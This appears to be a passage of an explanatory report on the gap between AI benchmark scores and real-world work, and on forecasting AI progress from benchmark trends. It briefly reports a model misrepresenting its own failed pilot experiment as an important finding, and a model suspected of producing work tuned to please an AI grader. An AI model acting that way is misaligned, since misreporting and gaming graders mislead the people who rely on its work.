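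METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that by early 2026 AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing people and tasks and arrives at a speed-up of 20%. It uses assumptions chosen to favour large speed-ups, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could matter but isn't a best guess.

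The original 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes how AI affects programmers' speed. The finding about beliefs has held up better. METR still warns that developers' reports of large speed-ups can be unreliable, and the second trial gives no evidence that developers have become better at judging speed-ups.

METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Everyone worked on speeding up the same script for training a model, and the researchers randomly gave each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

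This was a pilot with a single task. It compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The design makes the comparison fairer, though, because participants can't withhold tasks and don't have to give up AI.

The figure also measures something different from METR's estimate, reported in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate is for the whole company's research, which also depends on work that AI doesn't speed up.

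Even when people are right that AI saved them time, the work may not be good. Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, on difficult scientific planning exercises. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders broadly agreed, estimating that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. But thezvi reports that no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

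### A model alone and a person with a model

The users in the developer trials were experts. Users who know less than the model may fail to draw on its knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people, described in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025).

Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a case written by doctors. They had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

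When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The knowledge was lost in the conversations between users and models. Users often left out some of the symptoms. The models often mentioned a right answer among several wrong ones, and users didn't know which to choose. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

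The participants weren't ill. Real patients know more about their symptoms than a short description contains and have more reason to ask a follow-up question, so they might do better, although frightened people could also do worse. The researchers also tried replacing the human users with simulated patients, but the simulations didn't predict the failures that occurred with people. Measuring how well people will do with a medical chatbot therefore requires testing it with people.

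Medical cases might be unusual, because even describing symptoms takes some skill. In *ChatBench* (2025), Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman looked for the same gap in ordinary exam questions. They collected answers to 396 MMLU questions from people alone, from a model alone, and from people who could discuss the question with the model. The data include more than 7,000 conversations with two models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1.

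A model's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how accurate people were when they used it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A benchmark gives the model the whole question and its answer choices, whereas a person may ask about only part of the problem or stop before the model has finished helping. The person may also know something useful or notice a mistake.

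Chang and colleagues had more success with simulated users than Bean and colleagues did. After they trained a simulator on some of the real conversations, its estimates of people's accuracy on new questions correlated much better with the actual results. Such a simulator could make this kind of testing cheaper, but it would have to be retrained on new conversations whenever people change how they use AI.

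### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

A benchmark can also mislead when no user is involved, if it accepts work that a project's maintainers would send back. Even on the SWE-bench Verified tasks that aren't broken, a fix that passes the tests may not be good enough to use.

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 SWE-bench tasks from three projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. For each fix, they decided whether they would accept it and, if not, gave their main reason.

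The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. This time they accepted only 68%. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark's before adjusting for the same maintainers' reviews of human fixes, and 24 points below afterward. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

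The maintainers rejected some fixes over style and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a fix as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes cleared this bar, but the AI scores were still roughly half of what the tests implied.

The reviewers also looked at a few AI fixes that had failed the tests, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. They found only one such case in 27 tasks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. But METR's sample was small and covered only three of the 12 projects, and a fix that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

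The comparison was harder on the models because they had only one try, while a human developer normally gets comments on a first attempt and improves it. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The maintainers did make the comparison easier for the models by ignoring missing tests, which they would normally have asked for.

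In an earlier, smaller review, METR's own staff judged one model's work on 18 tasks. The changes were much larger, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 in the later review. Becker and colleagues had noticed something similar in the projects from their trial, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the central part of a task working but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Developers still had to finish that work, which helps explain how they could be slower with a model that solved about half the tasks on a benchmark.

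The newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. The reasons for rejection were already changing. Claude Opus 4 had fewer fixes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but more whose only serious fault was poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably worse than the Claude models.

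It is less clear whether the gap was growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

### Two models that tie on an index

In the study of office work mentioned above, published on November 17, 2026, Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with expert grading for the latest models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capability index, but Hong found that on Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

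The project grew out of a much simpler test in February 2026, when the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI. He judged the results by whether he would want to use them, and all of them failed. Epoch AI describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine on the surface but had so many problems, even after two rounds of staff comments, that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

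Epoch ran a larger version in October, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, with no human help. Epoch graded the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of those items it got right.

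Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% in October, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the points they missed may be the hardest. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it didn't allow the models it was testing enough text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have left anyone who relied on the report worse off than if they had no report.

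If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's update gained about 17 points on Epoch's work and OpenAI's gained nothing, but it is risky to conclude this from two small studies. Suppose the difference between two models' marks has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. Over October's 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 30/√11, or about nine points. A 17-point gain would be just under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

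The grading could also be biased. Epoch chose the tasks, wrote the rubric and graded the results by hand, so a model whose habits match Epoch's taste has an advantage. In October, Hong and colleagues faulted Fable 5.1 for making a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a simple one. That seems a fair criticism, but another organisation might have wanted the extra detail. Grading by outsiders who don't know which model or person did the work would reduce the risk of bias.

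Changes to the set of tasks also introduce a bias. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult, but it lowers the average and hides the kind of progress that the project is meant to detect.

Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative, which fits Epoch's result. thezvi thought the model was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, the way to notice would be to have people grade the work. This time users' impressions agreed with the experts, perhaps because the users were judging work in front of them, whereas METR's developers had to judge how long a task would have taken under conditions they never saw.

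Other tests of professional work put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. IBTimes UK reports that, by OpenAI's figures, it passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Fable 5.2 on one benchmark. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, though they found it bad at software engineering. Legal assignments come with a detailed brief, while much of Epoch's work involves deciding what is worth doing. Epoch's result may therefore be accurate for research but a poor guide for a law firm.

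### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap is easiest to explain when the researchers changed only one thing. The medical trial used the same models and cases throughout, and results fell when a person had to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply, so that gap came from the interaction between user and model. In METR's review, maintainers reviewed the same code that automatic tests scored, so the gap came from the difference in standards. Epoch's comparison changed the tasks, the graders and the scoring rule at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the 17-point gap.

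The scoring rule alone can make a big difference to results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 scored about 16% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which fails any work that human judges find worse than a paid professional's version. Epoch, by contrast, gives partial credit. Suppose a model meets each of a job's ten requirements 65% of the time, independently. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). If it meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all ten 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do most of a job well and still rarely produce something usable, and how a moderate rise in partial credit can bring a large rise in finished jobs.

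Newer models should close some of these gaps more easily than others. Better code would satisfy more maintainers. But the models in the medical trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. A newer model would have to ask users about missing symptoms and make clear which possibility matters most. All three models in that trial are now obsolete, so their results can't show whether current models do this.

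The gap sometimes comes partly from the unit of measurement. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's time horizons suggest. OpenAI's October estimates do look lower. Their 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 11.3 hours.

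Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which probably explains part of it. But METR's hours are for a newcomer to the project, who can take at least five times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's hours are for its own researchers, who know the code, that could explain the whole fivefold difference.

A difference in units would not explain Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, because such a difference should stay roughly constant. Naam supports that claim by comparing OpenAI's data with extrapolations of METR's trend, so the growing gap could also mean that the extrapolations are wrong.

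## Extrapolating benchmark trends and checking the forecasts

Forecasters use benchmark results to predict the next score on one benchmark, the next value on a combined scale, or the date when AI will be able to do some real job. In this table, each row needs the assumptions of the rows above it as well as its own:

| Forecast | Example | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Next score on one benchmark | the best score on SWE-bench Verified next January | scores keep following the same curve, on the same tasks and with similar setups |
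| Next value on a combined scale | the top capability score in a year's time | the yearly gain stays the same, and the scale keeps its meaning as new benchmarks replace old ones |
| Arrival of a real-world ability | an agent that can finish a month-long software project for a company | the relation between the scale and real work holds beyond the range that anyone has measured |

Forecasters can back-test predictions of scores and scale values against years of past results, but they have far fewer real-world outcomes to check predictions against.

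### Predicting scores from computing power

Developers know how much computing power they will use to train a model before they start, so it is an obvious predictor of benchmark performance. David Owen tested this predictor on BIG-bench in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient because small models are cheaper to run, so Owen first converted each model's training computing power to the minimum needed to reach the same loss. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict performance averaged over many tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

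An average score across many tasks is easier to predict than a score on one task, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a forecaster typically misses by 20 points on each of 200 tasks. If the errors were independent, the typical miss on the average would be 20/√200, or about 1.4 points. Real errors aren't independent, since tasks require some of the same skills, but some still cancel. This is little help to someone who needs a forecast for one particular task, such as finding security holes.

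Benchmark scores are hardest to forecast while every model is still failing. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model 1.5 units below the difficulty level should score 1%, and a model one unit below should score 5%. Chance can easily hide that difference, even though half a unit is almost a year of progress at the recent rate. This is one reason the scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were little help in predicting the 81% that followed within the year.

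### Predicting one benchmark from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, and ran a principal components analysis. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explained about 97%. They then assumed that

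score on a new task = σ(*β* · *S* + *a*)

where *S* is the model's position on the three components, and *β* and *a* are numbers fitted for each task. Within a family, *S* rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power, which is why computing power alone predicts poorly across families.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. On two collections of agent tasks, they held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions were accurate even though the models used for fitting scored more than ten points lower. This is a good result, but it is based on only three held-out scores.

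The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The predictions were still accurate. This is better evidence than a back-test because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the published formulas to fit results that didn't exist yet.

The method uses a new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its scores on harder ones, so someone has to build and test the model first. This seriously limits its use in forecasting, because predicting when models will reach a given score also requires a trend over time.

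### Six methods and one forecast that came due

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of making dated forecasts. Each starts from either the computing power used to train a model or the model's release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a general measure of capability, either the model's Arena rating or its first principal component.

They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that were the best available at the time. These are the typical errors across six benchmarks, in percentage points:

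| Intermediate step | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the most accurate forecasts with either intermediate step, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But the methods were tested on few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are a poor guide to how well these methods work a year or more ahead.

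For their real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings, which are public for nearly all leading models. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents in a simple scaffold would score 54%. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for the new reasoning models.

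The best score in early 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points too high, a smaller miss than the method's typical error in the back-test. The forecast was probably too high because the method assumed that scores could rise to 100%, whereas OpenAI's later audit implied that even a perfect programmer might get only about 84%. Flaws in a benchmark can therefore make a score forecast wrong even when the forecaster is right about the models' abilities.

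The same paper shows how fast the uncertainty grows. Its central forecast was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasts like these would be much less useful if important abilities appeared without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called such abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in a 2023 paper, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", that these jumps in performance depend heavily on how testers score the task.

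Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with the same probability, and scores a point only if all five digits are right:

| Chance of getting a digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

Giving a model credit for each correct digit in arithmetic shows steady improvement, while counting only whole answers shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Someone who had tracked the digit scores could have predicted the jump. It still matters to anyone who needs correct sums, since a partly correct answer is useless to them.

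Smooth progress can also look sudden when a chart has too few models. Ruan and colleagues point out that with only five models spread over an enormous range of computing power, a steep curve looks like a jump. With dozens of models, they found smooth S-shaped curves on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They could often predict where scores would start rising sharply using only models that scored slightly better than chance.

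For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers' usual dividing line between weak and strong models made the prediction too easy, because many of the "weak" models were already near perfect. They therefore fitted the curve to models with at most a quarter of the usual computing power and removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors. These changes made the test fairer, although the researchers chose the new line themselves.

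These results make it unlikely that most jumps are unpredictable in principle. They are weaker evidence that forecasters will predict the next one, because everyone already knew that these four tasks had become solvable. Many tasks also have no equivalent of counting digits. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model can become steadily more confident in the right answer but still choose a wrong one because its confidence in that one has risen even higher.

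### Carrying the combined scale forward

A combined scale avoids some of these problems because it isn't tied to one test. Among models that were the most capable at release, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues back-tested this by fitting a straight line to the models available at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the next year. All the models that then set new records were reasoning models, a type that OpenAI introduced that same month. The small error is encouraging because they deliberately chose a date close to the worst case, but this is a single test over about a year.

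The paper gives two doubling times for the time horizon at this rate, "around 5 months" in the main text and about 4 months in a footnote. The earlier formula supports the footnote's figure. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the time horizon by *e*^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the doubling time is 12 × ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months. A doubling time of five months corresponds to a gain of 0.45 units a year, the slow end of the range.

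We can check a six-month forecast that starts from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with a capability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, capability would rise by 0.275 to 2.925. The predicted time horizon in February 2026 is *e*^(3.69 × 2.925 − 4.58), or 499 minutes (about 8.3 hours). The range of growth rates gives 6.9 to 10.4 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that February. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The forecast is within that range, but so are many others. If we start from the same three hours for GPT-5 but use METR's older doubling time of seven months, we get 5.4 hours, which is also within the range. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between these two growth rates, even though they differ by a factor of 1.7.

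The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help narrow the range, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR might not find anyone willing to do it.

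METR introduced a larger set of tasks, version 1.1, in January 2026. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already considered that set nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published its latest position on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. For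 example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

### Has progress sped up?

Extrapolating a steady trend gives bad forecasts if the rate of progress is changing. Ho and colleagues built a test for acceleration that fits two straight lines to the leading models' capability scores, joined at whatever date fits best. It raises an alarm if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

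They tried the test on simulated data in which they knew whether progress had sped up. When progress doubled in speed, the test usually detected the change within two to three months, with moderate noise in the scores. With eight times as much noise as in the cleanest simulations, detection took about four times as long. When progress didn't speed up at all, the test still falsely detected a speedup 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions.

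A false alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. If progress speeds up in 20 of 100 periods and the test detects every one, it will also give about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only about 40% of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

On the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it. That ratio of 1.95 is just under the threshold, so the test did not raise an alarm. For time horizons, it would mean that the doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3, which is close to the drop from seven months to four that Kwa and colleagues had suggested for 2024.

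Both analyses cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The date is also odd, because a change caused by reasoning models should have come in September 2024 or later. Something else may have contributed, or there may have been too few leading models to date the break to within a few months.

The choice of scale can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. According to figures Lee gives, the best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes). Steady improvement would therefore have looked unusually fast on METR's chart during that period. The capability score avoids this problem because it doesn't use human times, but whether its trend looks straight depends on the logistic curve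 its makers chose.

There is now evidence of a second and more important break. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and concluded that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about twice as fast as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

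The break is clear only when the chart includes three models that Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, Zvi concedes, one could argue for a single step up when Claude Mythos arrived and no change in the rate. A single step of five points would leave a forecast based on the old trend five points too low every year, while a doubled rate would make the error grow each year. The two can be distinguished only with models that come after the step, and so far most of those are private.

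Adding private models could also exaggerate the change. If a chart dates public models by their release and private ones by their completion, the private ones will appear too early and make the end of the line too steep. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the 2024 break because it drew on interviews and training data as well as scores, but outsiders can't check most of the case for it.

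### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Others have argued that progress is about to slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the inflection point and slows afterwards. The best fit put that point at June 6, 2025, which had already passed.

By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimize errors in the time horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons the most weight. METR fits the logarithm, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. An estimate of 22 minutes for a 2-minute horizon and an estimate of 180 minutes for a 160-minute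 horizon are both 20 minutes too high, but the first is eleven times the true value and the second is about 12% above it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

METR writes on its time horizons page that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. When most of the data come from that part, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

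Later models are evidence against the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best time horizons were around two hours in June 2025, so an inflection then would imply a ceiling of roughly four to five hours. In the month the paper came out, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, but that only raised GPT-5's estimate from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, far too little to explain the difference.

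The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues treat a model's time horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it:

time horizon = *g* × base × (1 + *k* × reasoning)

Here *g* and *k* are constants, and each technology follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper proves that multiplying several such curves, spaced out in time, produces growth that looks exponential until the last technology matures, and then levels off. On this view, the long exponential trend came from successive breakthroughs and will end when they stop.

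This model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until July 2026, so only later results can distinguish them. METR's November update reported continued exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, which counts against a plateau in 2026. It doesn't refute the general idea behind the model, because a defender can always say that another breakthrough has arrived, such as AI that speeds up AI research. The underlying disagreement is about whether new breakthroughs will keep coming, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curve fitting can't settle it. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

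The exponential trend holds under different analyses of METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

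An error that affects all human completion times equally shifts every horizon together, as a different choice of tasks would. An error changes the slope of the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. That could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

### What happens when the benchmark changes

A long trend usually has to combine results from different versions of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the public data because the data couldn't support the forecast.

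In one check, Costa compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks. The relation had a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling on the old version became an increase of about 2.3 times (2^1.206) on the new one. If the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage, a doubling would have remained a doubling. With this slope, growth that doubles the horizon every seven months on the old tasks would appear to double it every 5.8 months on the new ones.

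The 95% range for the slope was 1.02 to 1.39, so the change could be very small. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models. But the three early models on the old scale can hold down the slope of the whole line even if the recent part has become steeper, and METR noted that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. It is safest to compare growth rates using estimates from a single version.

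Whether MMLU-Pro spreads models out more than its easier predecessor, MMLU, can depend on the units. When Costa compared ordinary percentages for six models with scores on both tests, a difference of one point on MMLU became about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On the logistic scale used for capability scores, differences carried over almost unchanged, with a slope of 0.98.

More models in common would help. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take 23 to 31 of them, compared with the six or seven available. Test makers could increase the number by running a wide range of old models on each new version before retiring the previous one.

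### How thin the data are

The audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems Costa collected, up to August 12, 2026, had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026, because companies had stopped publishing the information. All 35 open models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Any curve fitted to compute and time horizons is therefore based on seven models that aren't typical of the rest.

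Of the 71 quantitative results in the collection, 52 (73%) came from METR. Costa calculates that the sources are less varied than if two had contributed equally. Agreement between forecasters who use different methods is less reassuring if they all started with METR's numbers, since any flaw in METR's tasks affects all their forecasts.

Costa chose the sample behind these percentages for this purpose, and he calls it "an audit sample, not a census". His choices affected the results. METR's 52 results appear to be 26 models counted twice, once for the 50% time horizon and once for the 80% one. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. He also took time horizons only from version 1.1, although METR had measured open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking before that version came out, according to its update log. The data on leading models are sparse, but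 the audit probably makes the gap between open and closed models look wider than it is.

### From a trend to an ability at work

Forecasting what AI will be able to do in a real job also requires extrapolating from test tasks to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this extrapolation fails so badly that METR's chart indicates almost nothing about the future of work. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, involve no cooperation or competition with others, and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR listed these differences itself. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and that the May result for Mythos, which caused alarm, was close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

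In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for the same pattern outside its own tasks, in fields such as self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster who wants a date for a particular job therefore needs that job's current time horizon as well as a growth rate. The data outside software are also less reliable.

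OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks allow a rough check on real work. Suppose we treat the two groups of tasks, 2 to 4 hours and 4 to 8 hours, as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates. The table shows the time horizons that result:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

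The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is in line with the benchmark trends and counts against Witkin's claim that those trends indicate almost nothing. The 80% horizon barely changed. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations implied. Agents may be getting much better at attempting long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

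The estimates in the 80% row are very uncertain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two groups. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, more than twice the March figure. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing success rates for tasks under two hours.

Even without the step to real work, the date of a distant milestone depends heavily on the starting point. This table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, if we start from METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

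| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.1 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the range) | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours (best estimate) | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end of the range) | November 2026 | July 2026 |

The dates in the bottom row have already passed. The task set METR used until November had tasks of at most about 30 hours, so it could not have shown whether any model met those dates.

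Reaching a 160-hour horizon would not mean that a model had taken over month-long projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI system's technical ability from its use in organizations and from its effects on society, which can come much later. The report, written for the research organization RAND, drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, finds that too few forecasts of advanced AI have come due for anyone to know how accurate such forecasts are.

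Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance on events that would make them change their plans. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. With this approach, governments don't need to choose a curve, but people would still have to decide what counts as "on its own". Claude's C compiler might qualify based on the amount of code, but a person designed the tests that kept the agents on course.

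## Forecasting contests and bets

A forecasting contest tests people's judgement much as a back-test tests a curve, with the advantage that no one can know the answers beforehand. Since 2021, organizers have asked people to predict the best scores AI systems will reach on particular benchmarks by particular dates. Some have also asked about things other than benchmarks, such as revenue and public opinion. Many entrants are *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier contests, usually on politics and world affairs.

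### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the record score as of June 30 in each of the next four years. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released.

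| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
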